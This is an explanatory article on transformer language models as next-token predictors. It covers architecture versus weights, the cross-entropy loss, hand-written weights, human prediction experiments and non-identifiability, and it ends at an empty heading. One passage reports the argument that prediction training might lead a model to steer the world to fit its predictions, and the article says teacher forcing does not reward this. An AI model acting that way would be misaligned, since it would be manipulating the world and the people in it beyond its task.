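# Transformers as next-token predictors: architecture, learned parameters and behaviour

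## What are a transformer's architecture, parameters and behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 first applied to translation. Developers train the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then train it to follow instructions and solve problems.

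Many people call these models "just auto-complete" and conclude that they cannot reason, or cannot do some particular task. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a blog post of May 2026, accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanics but rejects the conclusion. One reader commented that nobody who uses the phrase means to deny the later training. The reader added that many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that are strong or weak depending on the available data, seem to come from the large part next-token prediction plays in making the models.

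The two sides are partly talking past each other, because "it is just auto-complete" can mean at least four things:

- The format claim: the model outputs probabilities for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word.
- The training claim: next-token prediction shaped the weights, which are the numbers inside the network.
- The mechanism claim: the computation inside is only shallow word statistics, such as which words tend to follow which.
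- The limits claim: there are tasks that the model therefore cannot do.

The format claim is true of almost every large language model, and the training claim is documented for at least the first stage of training. People mostly argue over mechanism and limits. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) asks the usual question about mechanism, which is whether these models are "glorified" auto-complete that happened to memorise the internet or whether they perform new logical reasoning. The format does not settle that question, and distinguishing architecture, parameters and behaviour helps show why. The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations that a network performs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine which function those operations compute. The behaviour is what the model outputs over the range of inputs it meets, including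 text it generates over many steps.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, which turns an input text into a probability for each possible next token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the whole procedure in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The pseudocode is fewer than 50 lines long, including training and text generation.

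A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens. The sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." has 36 tokens if each character is a token, and 7 if each word is. Working systems use a mix of common whole words, word parts such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, so that they can spell any text. Each entry in this vocabulary has a number, and the tokeniser converts the text into a list of these numbers.

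Next the network looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) in a table of weights called the embedding matrix. It then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, because attention would otherwise treat the text as an unordered collection of tokens.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each time by multiplying with a matrix of weights. To update position t, it takes the inner product of t's query with the key of every position s up to and including t, divides by the square root of d, the length of the query, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

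share of position s = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_t · k_u / √d)

The result is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares. A mask sets the share of every position after t to zero, so the prediction at t cannot use later tokens. Every layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the existing vector. A rescaling step called layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a sensible range.

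After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

All of this amounts to a single function:

f(x₁, …, x_t; θ) = (p₁, …, p_N)

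Here x₁ to x_t are the tokens so far, N is the size of the vocabulary, p₁ to p_N are probabilities that add up to 1, and θ is all the weights, including the embeddings, the query, key and value matrices, and the feed-forward matrices. The architecture is everything in f apart from the values in θ. For example, *Transformer Architecture*, an online tutorial, builds GPT-2 in about 100 lines of Python, with the weights in a separate download.

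*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) writes the same function as p_θ(X_{k+1} | X_{1:k}), the probability of token k+1 given the first k. Multiplying these values along a text gives the probability of the whole text. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written as such a product, including the distribution of texts that a careful expert would write. The claim that a transformer outputs next-token probabilities is therefore true but rules out very little. It specifies the form of the output, but not which texts are probable or how the model computes their probabilities.

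### From probabilities to text

The function f outputs probabilities, and a separate loop of code turns them into text, so behaviour depends on the loop as well as on the weights. The code computes f on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. Before each draw, the code adjusts the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As τ approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. At τ = 0.5 the probability of 0.67 in the example above grows to 0.87.

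Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers, and he made this separation a rule of entry. The loop must sit outside the model and contain nothing specific to addition. His test is whether exactly the same code could be used for a different task by swapping in other weights. If so, the transformer is doing the adding; otherwise the surrounding Python code may be doing it.

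Training finds θ by gradient descent, which starts from random numbers and, for each piece of training text in turn, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. A text such as "The cat sat on the mat" provides several predictions to train on, including "cat" after "The" and "sat" after "The cat", and the mask lets the model make them all in a single forward pass. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A model without post-training is a base model.

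### One architecture with two sets of weights

A transformer small enough to work through by hand shows how much a transformer's behaviour depends on its parameters θ. Its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and it has one layer with one attention head. Each position has a vector of five numbers. The first three show which token is there (1, 0, 0 for A), the fourth is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and the fifth is always 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the feed-forward weights are all zero and there is no layer normalisation.

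The query depends only on the fifth number and equals 1 at every position. The key is 10 times the fourth number, so it equals 10 at the first position and 0 at the others. Every position therefore gives nearly all its attention to the first token. With three tokens in the text, the first token's share is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 2), or about 0.9999. The value is the three token-marking numbers multiplied by a weight v, and attention adds its result to the same three slots. The final matrix multiplies these slots by 10 to give the scores for A, B and C.

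Suppose the text so far is A B C.

With v = 0, attention adds nothing. The vector at the last position still marks C, so the scores are 0, 0 and 10, and softmax gives C a probability of about 0.9999. With these weights, the model predicts that the last token will repeat, whatever it is.

With v = 2, attention adds 2 to the slot for A. The three slots then hold 2, 0 and 1 (to within a thousandth), the scores are 20, 0 and 10, and A gets a probability above 0.9999. With these weights, the model outputs the first token, whatever it is. In the sampling loop, the prompt A B C continues as C C C C under the first set of weights and as A A A A under the second. The code is the same for both, and only one number in θ differs.

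The difference between the two functions also matters for the mechanism claim. Repeating the last token takes only the simplest word statistics, and a table with three rows could do it. No table that covers only the last two tokens can always output the first token, because A B C and C B C end in the same two tokens but need different answers. Wider tables fail on longer texts for the same reason. The first-token rule can itself fail in a text of more than about 7,000 tokens, where the tiny shares of attention on all the other tokens can add up to more than the share on the first. Replacing the 10 in the key with a larger number raises this limit.

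Random numbers in the same matrices would still produce three probabilities that sum to 1, but the probabilities would follow no useful rule. Training starts from such random numbers. Andrej Karpathy's microgpt is a single-file language model that learns to invent names one character at a time. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, its average penalty starts at around 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37 after 500 training steps, when plausible names begin to appear. This means that the probability the model typically gives to the actual next character rises from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 11. To generate city names or short poems instead, a user only has to change the training data.

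### Transformers that do not predict the next token, and predictors that are not transformers

The transformer architecture can be trained on objectives other than next-token prediction. Google trained BERT, a transformer, by hiding some of the tokens at random and adjusting the weights so that the network recovers them from the words on both sides. According to Phuong and Hutter, the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT is that BERT has no attention mask, so every position can draw on every other. DeepMind's Gato plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robotic arm. Its developers cut each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and feed them as a sequence through an input stage into an ordinary GPT-style transformer. Gato still predicts sequences, but the next item need not be a word. Biologists have also trained transformers on proteins, with amino acids as the tokens.

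Next-token prediction does not depend on the transformer architecture either. An n-gram model, the oldest kind of next-word predictor, is a table of counts. It looks up the last one, two or three words and returns how often each word followed them in the training text. Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before the transformer, update a summary of the text at each token and predict from it. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a summary, but their simpler update rule makes them faster to train. Some current language models mix architectures. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) lists 8 of the 32 layers in the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as attention layers. The other 24 are DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent.

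Malach trained a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of predictor, on short stories written in simple words, and it often generated plausible, grammatical stories. He also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention layers to multiply two 4-digit numbers, and its results were comparable to those of a 7-billion-parameter transformer. From these results and a theoretical argument, he concludes that much of the power of language models comes from token-by-token training rather than the choice of architecture. The experiments are narrow support for such a broad conclusion, because the stories were very simple and the multiplication data included the intermediate steps. But they show that next-token prediction can produce useful results in networks without attention.

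### Weights that nobody trained

A person can also write a transformer's weights directly, without training data. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for thinking about transformers in this way. RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise operation changes each position separately, for example by checking whether the token there is an x, and corresponds roughly to a feed-forward layer. A select-aggregate operation chooses, for each position, which positions to draw on and then averages some quantity over them, and corresponds roughly to an attention head.

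*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a GPT-style transformer. The compiler reserves separate slots in the vector for each variable in the program, translates each instruction into feed-forward or attention weights, and arranges these in layers so that each result is ready before a later step uses it. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are x. For the input x a c x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks every x with a 1, and one attention head averages the marks by attending equally to every token so far. Another program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many in the list are no larger, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves it there.

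Neither of these transformers predicts anything, so a definition of a transformer should not include prediction. Lindner and colleagues caution, however, that their compiled models are not necessarily realistic. They present the models' weights as ones that training could find in principle.

Other people have set weights without a compiler. vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes an evening spent assigning every weight of a GPT-2-like network so that it continues a simple sequence. *Loom* (2026) describes Tzamos's more ambitious construction, a seven-layer transformer whose weights encode an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. The transformer takes the program to run as input tokens.

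Papailiopoulos's contest accepts both hand-set and trained weights and ranks them separately. In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded adder had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both scored 100% on the test. He notes that hand-coded networks can be smaller because their weights need not be ones that gradient descent can find. Of the four claims, the format claim holds for the 10-parameter adder, since it outputs digits as next tokens. Its author chose the weights, so the training claim is false of it. The mechanism claim is also false of it, because attention lines up the matching digits and the feed-forward layer works out sums and carries. The format claim alone therefore cannot establish the training claim or the mechanism claim, whether or not those are true of large language models.

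Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks that play the arcade game Breakout, each in one reply and without tools. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and no attention, so they are not transformers, but they show on a larger scale what the toy example showed, that the same architecture behaves differently with different weights. Three sets of weights for the ordinary game scored 514, 550 and 307. A network written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on a board with left and right swapped and 0.0 on an upside-down board. New weights for the altered boards, in the same architecture, averaged 515 on both.

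The method did much worse on handwritten digits. Astra's networks recognised about 50% of them, compared with 82% for a simple comparison with the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Goworek and colleagues attribute the difference to whether there is a program to compile. A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a 9. Continuing an arbitrary paragraph of English is presumably even harder to reduce to rules, which is the practical reason developers train language models instead of writing them.

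Trained and compiled weights may be able to share one network. Sah widened the vectors of two pretrained language models, Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.2, and wrote arithmetic circuits into the new slots with no training. He reports accuracy on six-digit arithmetic of 100% for Qwen and 99.17% for Granite, compared with 61.7% and 42.2% when the same models were fine-tuned on 12,800 worked examples. These results come from one independent researcher and need to be replicated. If they hold up, some of the next-token probabilities in these models come from prediction training and others from a circuit that a person designed.

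### The phone keyboard

A phone keyboard and a large language model both predict the next word or token, and both are, roughly speaking, trained to do so on examples of text. Their architectures don't always distinguish them either, since keyboards have used n-gram tables, recurrent networks and, more recently, small transformers.

A phone keyboard's model and a large language model differ mostly in size and use. The keyboard model has to fit in a small part of the phone's memory and works from a short stretch of recent text. A large language model has billions of weights, and its training sequences often run to tens of thousands of tokens, sometimes to a million. Developers also post-train the large model to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. A phone user chooses each word from a few suggestions, whereas the software running a large language model samples each token and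 feeds it back in, sometimes thousands of times in a row.

Repeatedly tapping a phone keyboard's top suggestion removes that last difference, since it amounts to running the sampling loop by hand at a temperature near zero. On most phones, this produces grammatical but rambling text that soon repeats itself. The same loop around a large language model can produce a working computer program. The loop and the form of the output are the same in both cases, so the difference between the results must come from the function that the weights compute.

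## What does training on next-token prediction reward?

Training decides which function the weights compute. At each position in a training text, the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the training code scores them against the token that actually comes next. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log q(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

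Here x_1 to x_n are the tokens of the text and q is the model's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. The penalty in Karpathy's microgpt was this loss, and its starting value of 3.3 is the natural logarithm of 27.

### Why the true probabilities score best

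Suppose "Yours" is followed by "sincerely" 80% of the time and "faithfully" 20% of the time in a large collection of letters. If the model gives "sincerely" a probability of q and "faithfully" a probability of 1 − q, its expected loss after "Yours" is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). The slope of this loss with respect to q is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8, where the loss is lowest.

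| Probability given to "sincerely" | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

The minimum of 0.500 is the entropy of the true distribution, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact frequencies. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is 0.193 nats for a 50/50 guess. For any number of possible tokens with true probabilities p, the expected loss splits in the same way:

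Σ p ln(1/q) = Σ p ln(1/p) + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy and the second is the KL divergence. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is 0. The KL divergence therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. The entropy does not depend on the weights, so training can lower the expected loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the true ones.

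This makes the loss stricter than a count of correct guesses. In every row of the table except the first, "sincerely" is the clear favourite, but the 0.99 model does worse than the 50/50 guess because it is badly overconfident. A model that gave "faithfully" a probability of zero would have an infinite expected loss.

The "true" probabilities are how often each continuation appears in the training text, whether or not the text is correct. If 80% of the passages on some topic repeat a mistake, a model minimises its loss by giving that mistake a probability of 0.8. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied a related problem in sixteen open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks. They found that as base models became more certain of an answer during a chain of reasoning, the probability of the correct answer did not reliably rise.

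### From one token to a whole text

Written out, the chain rule for the probability of a text is:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Suppose a language has only three possible texts: "good morning" with probability 0.5, "good night" with 0.3 and "bad night" with 0.2. The first token is "good" with probability 0.8. After "good", the next token is "morning" with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and "night" with probability 0.375. After "bad", it is always "night". Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the full text, so "good morning" has probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This works for any probabilities on any set of texts. Each factor is the total probability of texts that start with the first i tokens, divided by the total probability of texts that start with the first i − 1. When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except the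 probability of the full text.

Next-token probabilities can therefore express any distribution over texts. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum, so the average next-token loss multiplied by the length of the text is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Minimising the next-token loss on a text is thus the same as maximising the probability the model gives to the whole text.

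This equivalence ignores how much computation is needed. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can write such texts easily by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. A model that generates from left to right has to produce the product first and then find its factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers. The factors have no entropy once the product is known, so a perfect predictor would incur no loss on them, but a real model will incur a high loss. If the texts gave the primes first and the product last, the model would only need to multiply.

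### What later tokens reward

During training, the model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the training text. If it gives "dog" the highest probability after "The" but the text continues with "cat", the next prediction is still based on "The cat". This procedure, called teacher forcing, means the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. When it later generates text, it must continue from its own output, and this mismatch causes errors.

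It might seem that the network learns, at each position, only what helps with the very next token. In a transformer this is false, because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. Write ℓ_t for the loss on the prediction made at position t, and h_s for a vector that one of the earlier layers computes at position s. The gradient that training sends back to h_s is a sum:

∂ℓ_s/∂h_s + ∂ℓ_{s+1}/∂h_s + … + ∂ℓ_{n−1}/∂h_s

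In a text of 1,000 tokens, the vector at position 10 can affect the predictions of all 990 later tokens, not just token 11.

For example, a character in a story might hide a letter inside a piano and come back for it two pages later. The token after "piano" is a full stop, and knowing where the letter is doesn't help predict it. But if the vectors at "piano" encode that the letter is inside, the model's predictions two pages later improve, so gradient descent shifts the weights towards producing such vectors. Researchers have since found evidence of planning inside trained models, which fits this account.

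The reward applies to the vectors but not to the choice of tokens, because the training text is already written and the model's outputs can't make the rest of it easier to predict. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for pure prediction would eventually lead a model to "steer", first by directing its own attention to the relevant parts of a problem, and perhaps also by changing the world to fit its predictions. The gradients above reward the first kind of steering. Teacher forcing on a fixed text does not reward the second kind, although a model might still acquire it as a side effect of something else.

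### From Shannon to neural language models

Next-token prediction goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1948, he defined entropy and produced imitation English from tables of letter and word frequencies. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked people to guess an unfamiliar text one letter at a time. One person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. In another version, people kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, given 100 letters of context. (A bit is 0.693 nats.) If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the figure would be about 4.75 bits.

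For decades, most language models were tables of counts like Shannon's. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the next word and gave each word a learned vector, so that what the network learned about one word carried over to similar words. Recurrent networks later used longer contexts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained one to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that a single unit in it tracked whether a review was favourable. The following year, OpenAI trained its first GPT model, a transformer, on next-token prediction.

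### Are people better at it?

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on web text that used a modern version of Shannon's game.

In the first, 60 people guessed the most likely next token in a passage, seeing the right answer after each guess. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. On the same data, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

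Tokens are an awkward unit for people, which may explain part of the gap. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people struggled with word pieces or because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models have learned well.

Counting correct first guesses also misses most of what the loss measures. No one can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens at every position, so the second experiment estimated people's probabilities indirectly. A participant saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, and chose one of 11 values between 1% and 99% as the probability that the first was real. An answer of 90% means the person considers the first token nine times as likely as the second. If h is the person's probability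 and y is the true token, adding up h(x)/h(y) over every token x in the vocabulary gives 1/h(y). Shlegeris and colleagues estimated this sum from a sample of about ten alternatives per passage.

They estimated human perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 1,640 such answers by 54 people. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is weaker than the first because the method treats all participants as having the same probabilities, some of them found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at giving calibrated probabilities. It still casts doubt on an earlier claim that people have a perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. That human figure came from fitting a curve to ratings of sentences by much weaker models and extrapolating far beyond the data.

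Beating people at next-token prediction is weak evidence that a model will beat them at other tasks. GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, yet people wrote far more coherent text. Prediction requires accurate probabilities for all the plausible continuations, while writing requires only one good continuation. Shlegeris and colleagues add that a model must use capacity for every feature that helps it predict, including features that don't affect coherence, and that predicting web text sometimes requires broader knowledge than any one person has.

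### Modelling what produced the text

Even ordinary prediction often requires a guess about something the text leaves unstated. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", that changes which words are likely. If c stands for the context, then:

P(next | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(next | c, text)

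Suppose that "beer" has a probability of 0.4 in a bar scene and 0.05 in a restaurant scene. A model that assigns equal probability to the two scenes gives "beer" a probability of 0.225. A model that infers from an earlier sentence that the friends are in a bar gives it 0.4, so its loss is 0.575 nats lower when the next word is "beer". The loss therefore rewards inferring the context, even though the training data doesn't label it.

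Several people have extended this reasoning to much harder cases. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. Predicting that name more accurately takes more understanding of the plot. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including people's thoughts and feelings. He also thought a good enough model could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. They argue that a model able to predict the new answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the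 professor.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Prime factors are one of his examples. Another is the results section of a scientific paper, where the authors only had to report what happened but a predictor has to foresee it. A third is a speaker who makes up the word "mongo". Giving that word a 20% chance in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same asymmetry to answer the common claim that a model trained on human writing cannot become smarter than the smartest writers.

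Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the comparison makes no sense without a required level of performance, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to compare the two tasks at perfect performance. He was disputing the argument that imitating human text could never require abilities that humans lack. A later reviewer criticized the title because it makes a claim about what the trained models are, while the post shows only that the training task is prediction. The post supports the training claim, but the mechanism claim needs separate evidence.

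### How good does the prediction have to be?

The physics argument is sound as a conditional. If a model can predict original answers in physics, it has the ability those predictions require. But actual training stops well short of perfect prediction, and it can reward a rare ability very little.

Suppose that one token in ten million depends on an original piece of physics, and that having the ability raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.5. This reduces the loss by 3.9 nats on that token and by about 0.0000004 nats per token on average. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, the model could get the same average reduction by making each actual "the" less than a thousandth of one percent more probable, without raising the loss on other tokens. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the ability, because the same reasoning would presumably help with many other tokens.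 Even so, a model can have a very low average loss without being able to do what the professor does, and two models with equal loss can behave differently.

Computation sets another limit. Yudkowsky points out that people may craft a text over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict each word of it in a fixed number of layers. He treats this as a sign of how demanding the task is, but it is equally a reason to expect that a model will not fully succeed at it, and he says that GPT will not factor large numbers. Training data is also limited, and a model can lower its loss on a passage that recurs in training by memorising it. The physics argument therefore specifies an answer that appears for the first time.

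Nobody can tell from the measured loss how close a model is to perfect prediction, because the loss is entropy plus KL divergence, and the exact entropy of the text on the internet is unknown. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning steps in the training texts carry information about the answers, the same holds for any model whose KL divergence from those texts is small enough. The proof does not establish that any particular model is that close.

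In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever – We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever said that existing models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his 2023 argument, which was about what very good prediction would require.

The argument does establish that the loss rewards a better model of the source whenever that model would improve the predicted probabilities, even if no human could predict as well. Whether gradient descent produces that improvement depends on the architecture, the data and the amount of training.

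### A theorem about longer stretches of text

Cao and Vempala's main theorem shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can produce coherent longer passages even if its predictions aren't near-perfect. They imagine a distinguisher, a yes-or-no test applied to the opening of a real document and the k tokens that follow. It might check grammar, or whether a calculation is valid. Its advantage is the difference between the rates of yes results for the model's continuations and for the real ones. If a test detects a broken rule in 30% of the model's continuations and in none of the real ones, its advantage is 0.3.

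The proof shows how to use any successful test to lower the loss. In the example, multiplying the probability of every rule-breaking continuation by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, and rescaling so that the total is 1 again reduces their share from 30% to about 24%. Every valid continuation becomes more probable, which lowers the loss by 0.081 nats on each stretch of k tokens. In general, a test with advantage a makes it possible to lower the loss per token by at least a²/4k.

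A slightly larger network can carry out this correction, so if the best network of one size still fails some test by more than ε, the best network of the next size up has a loss at least ε²/4k lower. If the larger network improves by less than that, no test of the permitted kind has an advantage greater than ε against the smaller one. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss cannot keep falling by that much forever, so most sizes pass. If the first size is chosen at random from a wide enough range, training two networks is enough with a probability of at least 0.9, and this doesn't require knowing what the tests are.

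Cao and Vempala consider training texts made of correct multi-step calculations that a small network could check. Minimising the next-token loss on these texts yields a model whose calculations, up to k tokens long, are almost always correct. The required network size grows with the cube of k and does not depend on document length.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and it limits the tests to recurrent networks below a certain size and running time. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee, and that this loss is an average over the true distribution of texts rather than a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training data would be enough. The guarantee covers only the next k tokens after an opening from a real document. It also concerns only the output, so two networks could pass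 all the same tests while computing their answers differently.

The largest practical obstacle is running time. The corrected network goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, which means about 10⁴⁷ continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 and k = 10. Cao and Vempala note that some kinds of text allow shortcuts, but they expect none for prime factors. A small network can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors and confirming that they are prime. The theorem therefore guarantees a model that passes this check, but running that model would probably take impossibly long.

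## Does a low prediction error fix what the model does?

Cao and Vempala's guarantee covers only continuations of real documents, and the training loss has a similar limit. The loss averages over texts, weighted by how often each occurs, so a text that never occurs has no effect on it and a rare text has very little.

In the language with only three texts, "good morning", "good night" and "bad night", the text "bad morning" never occurs. A perfect predictor of that language could end the text after "bad morning" or repeat "morning" a hundred times, and its loss would be the same either way. A transformer still outputs probabilities after "bad morning", but the training texts don't determine them.

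Suppose that a certain kind of prompt appears in one text in a billion, and that two models' losses differ by 10 nats on each of those texts, so that one model gives the actual continuation a probability about 22,000 times higher. Their average losses then differ by only 0.00000001 nats per text, which is far too little for a developer to notice, even though people using the models might type such prompts every day.

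### Strings that break the pattern

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what transformers do with prompts of zero probability. They trained small transformers on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, up to 256 letters long. Every training string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models eight-letter prompts that no valid string begins with, such as bbaabbab. No continuation can fix the order of the letters in that prompt, but adding two more a's would make the counts equal.

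The loss contains no information about which continuation is better. The ordinary models still made the counts equal in 43.7% of cases, up from zero before training. This rate is an average over 20 random seeds (the starting points for the random numbers used in training). For comparison, Reizinger and colleagues trained other models with an extra loss term on pattern-breaking prompts, using completions with either equal or unequal counts.

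| Training | Loss on valid strings | Counts equal after a pattern-breaking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples of unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples of equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% |

The three losses are only roughly equal, though Reizinger and colleagues treat them as the same. The loss in the last row is about 7% lower than in the first, a larger gap than the typical variation between seeds. The first two rows are a better comparison, because their losses differ by less than that variation while the behaviour differs completely. Because of the extra examples, the experiment shows which behaviours are possible at a low loss, not which ones ordinary training produces. The evidence for the latter is the 20 ordinary runs, which ranged from 34% to 63%.

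The loss cannot explain the 43.7%, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some of the functions that fit the data rather than others.

### What a perfect loss leaves undetermined

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single it out from all its rivals. Reizinger and colleagues describe three ways in which language models fall short of this:

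- Functional non-identifiability: two models give the same probability to every text that occurs, but continue impossible prompts differently, as with the a's and b's.
- ε-non-identifiability: two models are within a tiny KL divergence, ε, of each other, but only one of them has some important property.
- Parameter non-identifiability: two sets of weights compute exactly the same function, but respond differently to further training.

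Reizinger and colleagues illustrate ε-non-identifiability with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model with this ability continues "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Chopin was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that a perfect predictor of a certain kind of artificial text answers such prompts correctly once they contain enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues start from that perfect predictor and change it only on prompts that consist of n examples and a question. If the best answer has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, they change these to 0.449 and 0.451, so that the most probable answer is now wrong.

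The change raises the loss by at most about 0.7 nats on each such prompt, and prompts in this format become exponentially rarer as n grows. If each additional example makes them ten times rarer, the KL divergence for n = 10 is below 0.0000000001 nats. A model can therefore come arbitrarily close to perfect prediction and still fail at in-context learning on long prompts. The proof constructs this model by hand and does not show that gradient descent would find it. Trained language models do learn from examples in their prompts, so something other than the size of the loss must help explain why.

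Different weights can produce the same function (parameter non-identifiability), as in the three-token transformer with hand-set weights. At the first position, its query was 1 and its key was 10. Only their product affects the output, so a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 5 would give exactly the same outputs. But plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so one small step on the same data changes the product about 3.5 times as much for 1 and 10 as for 2 and 5 (1² + 10² = 101, compared with 2² + 5² = 29). Two models that give identical outputs for every input can therefore start to differ as soon as someone fine-tunes them.

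### Equal loss, different results

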